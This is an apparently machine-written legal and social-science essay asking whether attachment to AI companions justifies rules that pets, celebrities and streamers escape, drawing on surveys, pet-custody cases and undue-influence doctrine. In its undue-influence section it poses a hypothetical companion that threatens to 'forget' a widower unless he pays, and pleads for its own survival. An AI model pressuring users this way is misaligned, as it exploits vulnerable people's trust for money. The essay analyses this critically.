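# What distinguishes adaptive AI companions from other objects of human attachment in law

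## AI companions, attachment and the legal question

An AI companion is a conversational AI system built or used for an ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationship with a person. Some companions play a friend, others a lover, a film character or a dead relative. People type or talk to them, mostly on a phone, and some come back every day for years. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

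People also grow attached to dogs, celebrities and characters in novels, yet no legislature requires novelists to remind readers that their characters are fictional. Rules that apply only to AI companions therefore need a justification. Three features are the usual candidates. Companions are responsive, meaning that their behavior depends on what the user has just said or done. They allow personalization, which is the use of stored information about a user to shape later behavior toward that user. They can also be subject to engagement optimization, which means selecting designs or training a model so that users stay longer, return more often or pay more.

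Scholars define AI companions in slightly different ways. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes systems built for emotional relationships. The family law scholar Clare Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, finds a precise definition difficult but identifies direct engagement with the user and adaptation to the user as the distinctive features. Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, distinguish between AI companions as a product category and as a function. Replika is an app sold for companionship. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, but its open-ended conversation and its record of a user's preferences lead some people to form the same kind of bond with it. The definition above covers both with the words "built or used".

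### How a companion works

An AI companion runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to hold a conversation. Along with the user's messages, the app gives the model a persona, which is a written description of a name, history, temperament and way of speaking. Either the user or the operator (the business that provides the companion, whether or not it built the model) can write the persona.

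An AI companion usually remembers things through saved text that the app gives back to the model later. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her mother will have an operation on Thursday. The app saves a note of this. On Friday it includes the note in the model's input, along with the persona and the latest messages, and the companion asks how the operation went. This requires no change to the underlying model, only an addition to the file that the operator holds about the user.

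The last part is the business model. Operators earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. One example is Character.AI, where users create characters or talk to those that others have made. Its then chief executive said that it had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, as 刘 (2026) reported in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Annualized revenue was only a little over $30 million, or about $1.50 per monthly user per year, while running the service cost several million dollars a month. Long conversations evidently do not generate revenue by themselves, but such an operator has every reason to look for ways to make them do so, and advertising income in particular grows with time spent.

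Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid, and linked to resources for anyone who needed support. For some weeks, millions of people had relationships on the platform that could continue only if it was sold. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would continue.

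### How many people use companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend almost entirely on what a survey counts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share at 27% of US adults who use the internet. The center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Pew Research Center asked more narrowly in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), where 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

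The two results are closer than they look. Among the Elon survey's companion users, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adult internet users. About one American adult in twenty is a better starting point for the legal question than one in four. Younger adults use chatbots this way more often. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 use them for companionship and 20% for emotional support.

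Figures for teenagers also vary with how broadly "companion" is defined. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. When Pew Research Center surveyed the same age group that autumn, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation; *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The figure for emotional support, however, was 12% in both surveys.

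The pattern is similar outside the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, and in most countries they were most likely to rate the relationship as middling. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds had tried a companion, and about half of those used one regularly. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a French survey in which 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds, who are below the usual minimum age of 13, regularly used companions.

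Young people can use AI without being devoted to it. In a US census of 9- to 17-year-olds that covered chatbots and companions together, 11% of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they could not live without. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) explains this by noting that many children treat AI as a tool. These figures provide little evidence about the smaller group who use dedicated companion apps.

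### What attachment means

Psychologists define attachment as a bond in which a person seeks closeness to something, draws comfort and security from it, and feels distress at losing it. Attachment theory began with infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adults, pets, objects and parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with celebrities or fictional characters who do not know the person.

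Researchers look for four markers of attachment. The first is seeking closeness, as when a toddler follows a parent from room to room. The second is distress at separation, such as a child feels on the first night of summer camp. The third is seeking comfort in distress, as when a woman who has just lost her job calls her sister. The fourth, security to explore, is easier to miss because it appears at a distance, as when a student takes a place at a faraway university partly because home will still be there.

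De Freitas argues that companion users show all four, and the evidence for some is better than for others:

- On closeness, users of Replika rated their companion closer than every human relationship except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all of their human relationships.
- On separation, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.
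- On comfort, experiments found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a companion.
- On security to explore, the evidence is thinnest, as De Freitas acknowledges. Some teenagers practice social skills on companions, but few studies compare the effect with that of other kinds of support.

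Active Replika users chose an app made for bonding and kept using it, so their answers do not represent everyone who confides in a chatbot. In the Elon survey's much wider group, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Attachment to companions is real but probably limited to a minority of users.

Attachment is also not a harm in itself. Most of what makes life bearable involves it. De Freitas wants to preserve the bond and remove designs that exploit it. Huntington has a similar concern, that attachment makes people vulnerable to whoever controls what they are attached to.

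### Like cases and relevant differences

Huntington argues that this vulnerability justifies regulation. Family law already supports good relationships between people and intervenes in abusive ones, so relationships are the state's business. On this view, the same interests extend to relationships with AI companions, especially because a profit-seeking company holds most of the power. This seems to answer anyone who thinks the law should stay out altogether. It does not yet explain why companions need a special rule, since dog owners are also vulnerable through their attachment and publishers also want to make money.

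An old maxim holds that like cases should be treated alike. Any two things differ in countless ways, but a difference is relevant only when it connects with the reason for the rule. An app can receive a message and answer it, whereas a novel can do neither, so responsiveness is relevant to a duty to respond properly when a user writes about suicide. It would be irrelevant to a rule on how long a company may keep intimate records, because that rule concerns the stored file. There may therefore be no single answer to whether companions are "different".

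Courts seldom strictly enforce the maxim that like cases should be treated alike against business regulation. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the US Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that restricted opticians but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, reasoning that a legislature may tackle a problem one step at a time. The maxim is mostly a test of good lawmaking, though it has more legal force where a rule burdens speech. It also leaves open which cases are alike. For AI companions, that depends on how they are classified, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* lists the candidates in current scholarship: consumer products, online platforms, medical tools, relationship-like technologies and autonomous agents.

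Arguments for special rules tend to conflate three questions: whether a feature is unique to AI companions, whether it causes harm, and whether the law can use it to draw a workable line. The answers can differ. An app that makes up a nightly bedtime story from the user's own day does something no novel can do, but it probably hurts nobody. Flattery can do a great deal of damage, but it isn't unique to AI companions, since people flatter each other too.

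The debate gives too much weight to whether AI companions are unique. If a human entertainer harms fans by the same method as an AI companion, consistency may call for a wider rule that covers both, but the similarity is not a reason to have no rule.

The main difficulty in assessing harm is establishing cause and effect. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether they had turned to AI because they were lonely or AI had affected their social lives. In the French survey, half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire also cautions that the direction of cause is unclear.

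A workable legal definition of AI companions is one that operators can follow and courts can apply. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. A rule limited to apps marketed as companions would therefore miss most of this activity, but extending it to anything that can serve as a companion would cover nearly every general assistant. Legislators have to resolve this difficulty when they write statutory definitions.

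### Five test objects

Five objects, all of which people do become attached to, help to keep the comparison honest:

- A dog reacts to its owner and learns that owner's habits. No company adjusts its behavior from a distance.
- A character in a novel reaches every reader in the same words, whatever the reader feels.
- A live streamer who answers viewers broadcasts in real time, reads out comments, may greet regulars by name and earns money from the audience.
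- A scripted virtual pet, such as the egg-shaped electronic toys of the 1990s, demands food and attention according to fixed rules.
- A companion app combines a language model with a persona, a memory and an operator that can revise all of them.

Any proposed justification for special rules on AI companions can be tested against the list of other objects of attachment. If the reason is that companions respond, it also applies to dogs, streamers and virtual pets. If the reason is profit, it also applies to streamers and novelists' publishers. The justification then needs to be more specific, or the rule needs to cover these other cases too.

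### Proportionality

A relevant difference shows that a special rule could be fair. Whether a particular rule is worth having depends on proportionality, a test that German courts developed and that courts in the European Union, Canada and elsewhere apply in various forms. Under this test, the rule must pursue a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, restrict no more than necessary and bring benefits that outweigh its burdens. US courts use different tests that share some of these requirements.

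Suppose a legislature worries that teenagers are becoming dependent on AI companions and bars operators from carrying over any information about any user from one conversation to the next. Protecting teenagers is a legitimate aim. It is uncertain whether the rule would help, because someone would have to show that memory increases dependence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards evidence on the psychological effects of companions as early-stage. The rule looks weakest on necessity, because it also covers adults, when the legislature could have limited it to minors or let users turn memory on or off.

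The final step is to weigh what would be lost. New York State's Office for the Aging gives AI companions to older people, Huntington notes, and the program grew from a pilot of 900 devices into a permanent line in the state budget. A device that could not remember its owner from one day to the next would be a poor companion. To justify that loss, the legislature could offer only an uncertain benefit to a different group of people. A less burdensome measure, such as a notice that the persona is artificial, could pass on much weaker evidence, provided that it does some good.

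## How law treats attachment to pets, celebrities and fan communities

Few statutes mention attachment, so it takes some work to find the baseline from which special rules for AI companions would depart. Much of the law protects an attachment from outsiders or regulates a particular transaction, without regulating the bond itself. While the protection is often weak, this generalization fits attachments to pets and celebrities fairly well, but it fits relationships between people poorly.

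### Pets as property

In June 2009 a mixed-breed dog named Avery escaped from a backyard in Fort Worth, Texas, and animal control picked him up. Jeremy Medlen went to collect him but did not have enough money for the fees, so the shelter hung a "hold for owner" tag on the cage. A worker put Avery on the euthanasia list by mistake, and the shelter put him down. Jeremy and Kathryn Medlen sued the worker for the dog's sentimental value. Their case, *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), reached the Supreme Court of Texas and became a leading American authority.

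The court accepted that the family's grief was real but refused to compensate them for it. A Texas owner can recover a dog's market value or, failing that, the economic value of its "usefulness and services". The rule dates from an 1891 case in which an owner recovered $25 for each of three poisoned Newfoundlands. A family pet that offers only company is worth very little by this measure.

The Medlens reasonably replied that Texas allows sentimental damages for destroyed heirlooms, so they might have recovered more for the stuffed body of their dog Avery than for the living animal. The court answered that lost companionship is a personal injury, for which Texas compensates only a few close family relationships, and that it would be odd to compensate people for losing a dog but not a brother. It also feared that wider liability would raise the price of veterinary care and leave more animals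 without homes. That prediction is plausible, but it came partly from veterinary and insurance groups with money at stake.

According to the law firm Venable (2025), pets are property in all 50 states, and most states deny owners damages for distress when someone negligently harms an animal. A Brooklyn trial court (Supreme Court, Kings County) made a narrow exception in *DeBlase v Hill* (2025). Nan DeBlase was crossing a road with her son's dachshund on a leash when a driver went through a stop sign and killed the dog beside her. New York already let people who were in danger themselves claim for the distress of seeing an immediate family member killed, and the judge extended this to a family dog on a leash.

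The son, Trevor, owned Duke but was not there, and he could claim only the dog's value and related costs, such as veterinary bills. The ruling depended on being present and in danger. If it had depended on attachment, his case would have been at least as good as his mother's. The ruling may not last, since Vet Candy's *New York judge declares dog an immediate family member* reported an appeal. Some other states allow owners to recover more. The judgment mentions a $10,000 award in Louisiana and a Tennessee statute that allows emotional damages in limited circumstances.

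European law reaches a similar result on different grounds. In 2019 a dog escaped on its way to the hold of an Iberia flight from Buenos Aires to Barcelona, and nobody found it. Its owner claimed €5,000 for her distress. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability, capped compensation for lost baggage at about €1,600 at the time, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a pet counts as baggage, and its *Air carrier liability* (2025) explains that the cap covers emotional as well as financial loss. The owner could therefore recover compensation for her distress only up to the cap. She could have asked for a higher limit by making a special declaration at check-in and paying any supplement. Verfassungsblog's *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (2025) objects that the ruling ignores how foreseeable an owner's distress is.

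A person who lost an AI companion through someone's carelessness would be in a weaker legal position than the Medlens. The Medlens owned their dog, Avery, but the user of an AI companion normally has only a license to use an app.

### Who keeps the pet

Attachment counts for more when a couple separates. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Financial or property* lists what judges consider in deciding who gets a pet, including "any attachment by a party, or a child of the marriage". Few property statutes refer to attachment more directly. Judges also consider past care, family violence and cruelty to the animal. They cannot order shared care, because the pet remains property and one person has to own it.

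California permits joint ownership of pets. The statute, in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, lets a judge consider the animal's care, which includes food, water, veterinary treatment and safe shelter, but does not mention the owner's feelings. New York has required judges to consider a companion animal's best interest since 2021. British Columbia courts have had to weigh specific factors since January 2024, according to Law360 Canada's *More than property, less than kids*. A Madrid judge gave an unmarried couple joint custody of a dog in October 2021 (Kingsley Napley, 2022).

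Illinois goes furthest in recognizing attachment to pets. From January 1, 2027, its courts may consider the emotional bonds between the animal and each party, whether or not the parties were married, and may order temporary visits to reduce the animal's stress. Proof of ownership alone may not settle the matter. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Illinois Law Expands "Pet Custody" Principles Beyond Marriage* stresses that the bond includes the animal's attachment to the person.

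English judges have no such statute but may ask similar questions. The Financial Remedies Journal's *FI v DO* summarizes a 2024 dispute over a golden retriever. The husband had seized the dog while his mother-in-law was walking it, and it ran back to the family home. Horse & Hound quotes the judge's starting point as "The dog is a chattel", meaning an item of movable property. But she gave more weight to who now looked after the dog than to who had paid for it. The wife had looked after it for 18 months, and it stayed with her.

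All these rules decide between two people who both want the animal. None gives an owner a claim against the breeder, who normally has no further role after the sale. The operator of an AI companion continues to run it and can change or end it, and pet law has no party in that position.

### Cruelty, breeding and sale

Cruelty laws restrict what owners may do to an animal, however much they love it. Texas bans cruelty, dog fighting and unlawful restraint, and the Supreme Court of Texas cited these bans as evidence that animals are a special kind of property. These laws protect the animal, so they have no obvious equivalent for a companion app unless the app can suffer.

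Sale rules are a closer parallel. New York has banned pet shops from selling dogs since 2024 to cut off puppy mills, which are large commercial breeders with poor conditions. The European Parliament approved the EU's first common rules on dogs and cats by 558 votes to 35, according to its *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026). The rules came into force on August 30, 2026, though Euractiv's *Die erste EU-Verordnung zum Wohlergehen von Hunden und Katzen tritt in Kraft* reports that most of them apply only from August 31, 2028, and some from 2041. Online advertisements will have to carry identification that buyers can verify. Sellers will also have to make buyers aware of responsible ownership, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, so buyers will hear about the burdens of owning an animal before they become attached to it.

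The regulation also covers a practice similar to engagement optimization. Breeders have long selected dogs for looks that appeal to people, including the flat faces of pugs and French bulldogs, which can make it hard for the animals to breathe. The Brussels Times' *EU adopts landmark rules to curb illegal pet trade, irresponsible breeding* (2026) reports that the new rules exclude animals with extreme body features from shows and competitions. The legislators acted because the selection hurts the animals, and nobody proposed protecting buyers from the dogs' appeal.

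One California rule does protect owners' attachment to their pets. Some pet shops used to arrange leases for puppies, and buyers who missed a payment risked losing the dog. Since 2018, California has voided most contracts that make ownership of a dog or cat depend on payments after the buyer has taken the animal home. Leasing a sofa is legal, but a family will go to much greater lengths to keep a dog, which gives the lender unusual power over the family. A subscription AI companion has the same structure, since the relationship lasts only while the user pays. The operator has a better reason to keep charging, though, because running a companion costs money every month.

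### Celebrities and their fans

The social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to describe the intimacy that television performers created with audiences they could not see. A viewer who has watched the same presenter every evening for ten years may feel that she knows him well, though he has never heard of her. De Freitas contrasts celebrities with AI companions on this point, noting that a celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not respond to the individual fan.

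The law rarely addresses fans' attachments, and constitutional protection for speech discourages legislatures from controlling the books and films that inspire them. It does more to protect celebrities. California passed the first American stalking statute in 1990, after an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. Celebrities can also sue advertisers who exploit their audience's affection without permission. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue over a Ford commercial that used a sound-alike, though the fans it misled were not part of the case.

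In advertising to children, the US Federal Communications Commission forbids "host selling", in which a character from a children's program promotes products during or next to that program. In 1974 it reasoned that the practice takes advantage of the trust between a child and a performer. The rule is therefore based on a parasocial bond, but it applies without proof that any particular child loves the character. EU law bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, and Quebec bans most commercial advertising to children under 13. Both apply even when the child has never seen the character before. Influencers, who depend on much the same trust, must generally disclose paid promotions.

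Adult fans get ordinary consumer protection. The US BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits using software to get around ticket limits, and a federal rule has required sellers to show the full price of live-event tickets since May 2025. After complaints about Oasis reunion tickets, Ticketmaster promised the UK's competition regulator in 2025 to give fans 24 hours' notice of tiered pricing. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined four sellers of K-pop merchandise in 2024 for obstructing refunds. Devotion makes these practices more profitable, because a fan of one band will not accept tickets for another, but the rules apply equally to casual buyers.

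### Live-stream gifts and spending by minors

Live-stream gifts are closer to companion apps because viewers pay to be noticed. A viewer buys virtual coins and spends them on an animated rose or sports car, and the streamer may read out the viewer's name. The platform takes a share. Most countries have no special statute limiting what an adult may give.

General contract law provides much of the protection for minors. In the United States, a person under 18 can usually cancel a contract, with exceptions such as contracts for necessities. Regulators have also pursued platforms that let children run up bills without a parent's consent. In 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for children's in-app purchases, and Google at least $19 million. Those cases depended on consent to the charge, so it did not matter whether a child had bought virtual fish food out of attachment to the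 fish.

China has gone much further. In 2021, fans of contestants on the talent show *Youth With You* bought large quantities of a sponsor's milk drink for the voting codes in the caps, and a video showed people pouring the milk into a ditch. That August, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to remove celebrity rankings and stop encouraging fans to spend. It also told them to keep minors from tipping celebrities or running fan groups. A 2022 directive barred minors from tipping live streamers.

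China's rules on fan communities come closest to regulating attachment itself, because they target the competitions through which fans prove their devotion. They restrict rankings, payments and group management, but they don't limit how devoted a fan may be.

### Does attachment itself trigger a rule?

Legal rules often exist because people form attachments, but they seldom depend on whether a particular person is attached. The Federal Communications Commission does not measure a child's love for a cartoon character, and a California court does not ask whether a family was fond of its leased puppy. Australian judges do consider attachment, but only to choose between two people who are already in court. Legislatures have a practical reason to write rules this way, because a seller can tell whether it is offering a lease but cannot easily tell how strongly a customer feels. A statute that applied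 only when a user had become "emotionally dependent" on an AI companion would be unusual and hard to follow.

The generalization also overstates how well the law protects bonds from harm by outsiders. The Medlens recovered nothing for their loss after Strickland had their dog put down. The Brooklyn judge let DeBlase claim for her distress only because the car could have hit her too. Where the law offers more protection, it usually does so by regulating the transaction.

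A deeper objection is Huntington's point that family law already intervenes in relationships. Courts remove children from neglectful parents and order violent partners to stay away. Since 2015, controlling or coercive behavior between partners or relatives has been a crime in England, even without physical violence. Licensing boards discipline therapists who sleep with their patients. In each case the state regulates how one person treats the other within the relationship, not only outsiders or sales.

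In each of the human cases, one party to the bond has the power to exploit it. A dog has very little such power, and the author of a novel cannot use a particular reader's grief to sell her the sequel. The baseline should therefore be narrower than the generalization suggests, because the law leaves a bond alone mainly when neither side can systematically exploit the other. Huntington counts technology companies among the parties that can, and a companion's operator does have such power, though evidence is needed to show whether it uses it.

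### Undue influence

The most useful doctrine for that situation is undue influence, which English courts of equity developed to undo gifts and contracts made under another person's sway. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) defines it as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. American courts often call a relationship that justifies this assumption "confidential".

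A claimant can prove the improper pressure directly. More often she relies on an inference, which the House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). It has two elements:

- She placed trust and confidence in the other party in relation to her affairs. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume influence without further proof.
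- The transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it.

If she proves both, the other party has to show that she acted of her own free will, typically with evidence that she had independent advice. If the other party can't show this, the court can set the transaction aside.

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Miss Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871 and taken vows of poverty and obedience. She then gave its superior, Miss Skinner, about £7,000 over several years, a very large sum at the time. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Miss Allcard had joined willingly, and Miss Skinner had not lied to her or kept the money for herself. The Court of Appeal still held that Miss Skinner's influence would have entitled her to recover what remained of the money, given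 her vow of obedience, the size of the gift and her restricted access to outside advice. She lost because she had left the sisterhood in 1879 and waited until 1885 to sue.

A business can be the stronger party. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), an elderly farmer mortgaged his house to his bank to support his son's company. The Court of Appeal set the arrangement aside because he had relied on the bank for advice and it had not made sure he got independent advice. Most customers do not have that kind of relationship with their bank, and Bundy's arose from his dealings with its staff.

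Romantic attachment can also make a person vulnerable. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), which the High Court of Australia decided under the related doctrine of unconscionable conduct, a solicitor was infatuated with a woman who did not return his feelings. She told him that she faced eviction and would kill herself if she had to leave her home, and he paid for the house. She had largely invented the crisis, and the court made her give the house up. She exploited his wish to look after her more than any wish for comfort. De Freitas also draws this distinction for AI companions, which can appear to need care as well as give it.

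### Could the doctrine reach an operator?

In a hypothetical case, a widower of 74 has talked to an AI companion every evening for two years. It has advised him about his medicines and a quarrel with his daughter. One night it writes that it will forget him unless he buys a lifetime plan for $2,000, and he pays.

The relationship is the harder element. People can be attached to someone without trusting that person's guidance, as when a fan worships a singer but does not expect her to manage his savings. The widower's case is stronger because the companion gave him advice and he relied on it. The operator's marketing matters too. Replika has advertised itself as "The AI companion who cares", and a company that uses such language would struggle to argue that its customers should not have believed it.

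The operator would have a weak argument if it replied that the widower trusted the persona and not the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case was a small claim about wrong fare information, so it did not settle anything about undue influence, but its reasoning applies here. A persona owns nothing and cannot be sued, and the operator received the $2,000.

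The widower's payment probably calls for explanation, though a $20 monthly subscription would not, since people routinely pay that much for entertainment. The operator would then have to show that he decided freely, which would be difficult if the warning about forgetting him was false or if the app had pressed him to pay that night. A waiting period and a suggestion that he talk to his daughter first would help the operator's case, although neither fully replaces independent advice.

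EU consumer law already contains a related idea that does not require a long relationship. It bans aggressive commercial practices, including exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. It also lists practices that are always unfair, such as telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy. The legislators evidently had door-to-door sellers in mind. An AI companion that pleads for its own survival makes the same appeal to pity, but it has no job, so the wording may not apply.

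The burden shift is the part of undue influence most worth borrowing, because it makes the stronger party justify a suspicious payment. The rest of the doctrine suits companions less well. Claimants must sue individually, and few people will do so over a few hundred dollars. The doctrine also requires a transaction, so if the widower had paid nothing extra but had stopped calling his daughter, a court would have no gift or contract to set aside.

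## Whether it matters that a companion answers back

If a user tells her AI companion that she has failed her driving test, it replies about the driving test. This is responsiveness, which even a thermostat has. Arguments about companions often shift from responsiveness to stronger properties. Apparent empathy is the impression that whoever wrote the reply understands how she feels. Real feeling would mean that the companion is sorry she failed. Reciprocity, in its ordinary sense, would mean that both sides have something at stake, so that she could let the companion down as she might a friend.

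Scholars use "reciprocal" in two senses, so they can seem to disagree when they do not. De Freitas calls companions reciprocal because they can respond to the individual. Huntington says the relationship is not reciprocal because only the human has emotions and vulnerabilities. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, the social work professor Nabila El-Bassel warns that responsiveness without "authentic reciprocity" creates an illusion of care.

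### From a reply to a rule

The argument that responsiveness justifies special rules goes by way of relationships. Huntington has made the fullest case of this kind, though she puts more weight on how users experience the bond than on responsiveness itself. Set out step by step, it has four premises:

1. A companion responds to its user.
2. Because it responds, the user comes to have a relationship with it, and often an attachment.
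3. That bond makes the user vulnerable to whoever controls the companion.
4. The state may act when one side of a close relationship has power over a vulnerable person on the other.

It would follow that the state may regulate how operators treat their users, even where it leaves publishers and toy makers alone.

AI companions respond to people, but so do dogs, streamers and virtual pets. Either companions respond in some special way, or the argument for distinguishing them depends on its later premises.

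### What companions share with pets

De Freitas compares five kinds of attachment target on seven features that he expects to strengthen attachment or the urge to give care. The comparison looks like this in simplified form, without the half marks that he allows for partial or inconsistent features:

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the individual ("reciprocal") | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
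| Appears to understand feelings ("empathetic") | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life ("sentient") | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Affirms the person's feelings ("validating") | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to criticize or reject ("non-judgmental") | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Makes people want to care for it | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The ratings are ideal types, simplified pictures of a class that need not fit every member. Some cats ignore their owners, and some celebrities, such as streamers who read out comments, do respond to their audience. The ratings are also one scholar's judgments rather than measurements, and a few are debatable. For example, objects get no mark for being non-judgmental, although a diary cannot criticize its owner.

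Companions share five of the seven features with pets, including responsiveness, and the other two, apparent empathy and validation, with people. Only companions have the full set, and some pairs of features are also unique to them. For example, nothing else in the table both appears to understand and is available on demand. A sympathetic friend may be asleep at three in the morning, and a dog that is available then cannot follow a story about a driving test.

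This combination may well explain why some people bond so strongly with companions. But it isn't yet a reason to regulate them, because being kind and easy to reach is not a wrong.

### Does a response create a relationship?

People and animals can become attached to things that never respond. Huntington's account of attachment starts with the psychologist Harry Harlow, who gave infant rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one of soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother for fifteen hours a day, even when the milk came from the wire one. Fans also grieve for celebrities who had never heard of them.

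Answering back isn't enough to create attachment either. ChatGPT answers as readily as Replika does, but its users feel much less close to it. Some of that gap may reflect who signs up for Replika.

In experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. The comparison with the assistant is the most informative because both programs respond. The researchers attributed the companion's advantage mainly to users' sense of "feeling heard". Over a week of daily use, the relief came back each time but did not build up. It seems that most of the comfort comes from apparent empathy, which responsiveness makes possible.

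The trial in which a random human peer reduced loneliness more than a companion did is hard to interpret, because the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A human peer can also introduce someone to other people, which may account for much of the benefit.

Whether such comfort amounts to attachment is contested. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, two of them not yet peer reviewed. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, who conducted the review, concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. In one of the studies, 90% of student Replika users felt moderate to high social support from the app, which could reflect either attachment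 or ordinary companionship.

De Freitas concludes the opposite, that users show all four markers of attachment. But his evidence for them comes largely from different groups, including 14 interviewed Replika users for closeness and a survey of teenagers for practicing social skills. This is weaker than finding all four in the same people. The review has limits of its own, since it was not exhaustive and its original search records did not survive. The dispute matters less for the legal argument than for psychology, because a user who would be badly hurt by losing a companion is vulnerable whether or not the companion also gives her the confidence to explore the world.

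An AI's responsiveness can also affect people's social lives when they have no bond with it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most used them mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

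Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. If the effect is real, though, it comes from having a machine that answers questions, and a rule for emotional companions would not cover it.

### What users lose when a company changes a companion

There is better evidence for the claim that a bond makes users vulnerable to the operator, because operators have twice made sudden changes that researchers could study. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, even for adult subscribers outside Italy, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which many found colder, though OpenAI had announced the change in advance.

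De Freitas and three co-authors examined both events in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two apps, made in the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

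These figures describe posts, so the mood of users as a whole may have changed less. A rush of angry people to the forum would raise the negative share even if everyone else felt the same as before. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are self-selecting and that the words are not clinical assessments.

The surveys help distinguish grief from a customer's annoyance. Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of other technologies, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey from the same research, taken shortly after role-play disappeared. Users who felt their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

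The evidence for ChatGPT is more mixed. A Syracuse University researcher analyzed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to bring back the old model, and found emotional attachment in about 27% of them. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, the study identified the forced switch as the key driver of the protest. Many of these people were complaining about an unwanted update, as users of ordinary software also do.

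Viewers also mourn canceled television series, but a companion's responsiveness makes its loss different in at least two ways. Viewers can watch the old episodes again, but a user cannot get replies from a saved chat log. A companion can also seem to reject its user, which a canceled series cannot do. Some Replika subscribers experienced the loss of role-play as a romantic rejection, because a persona that had welcomed their advances now turned them away.

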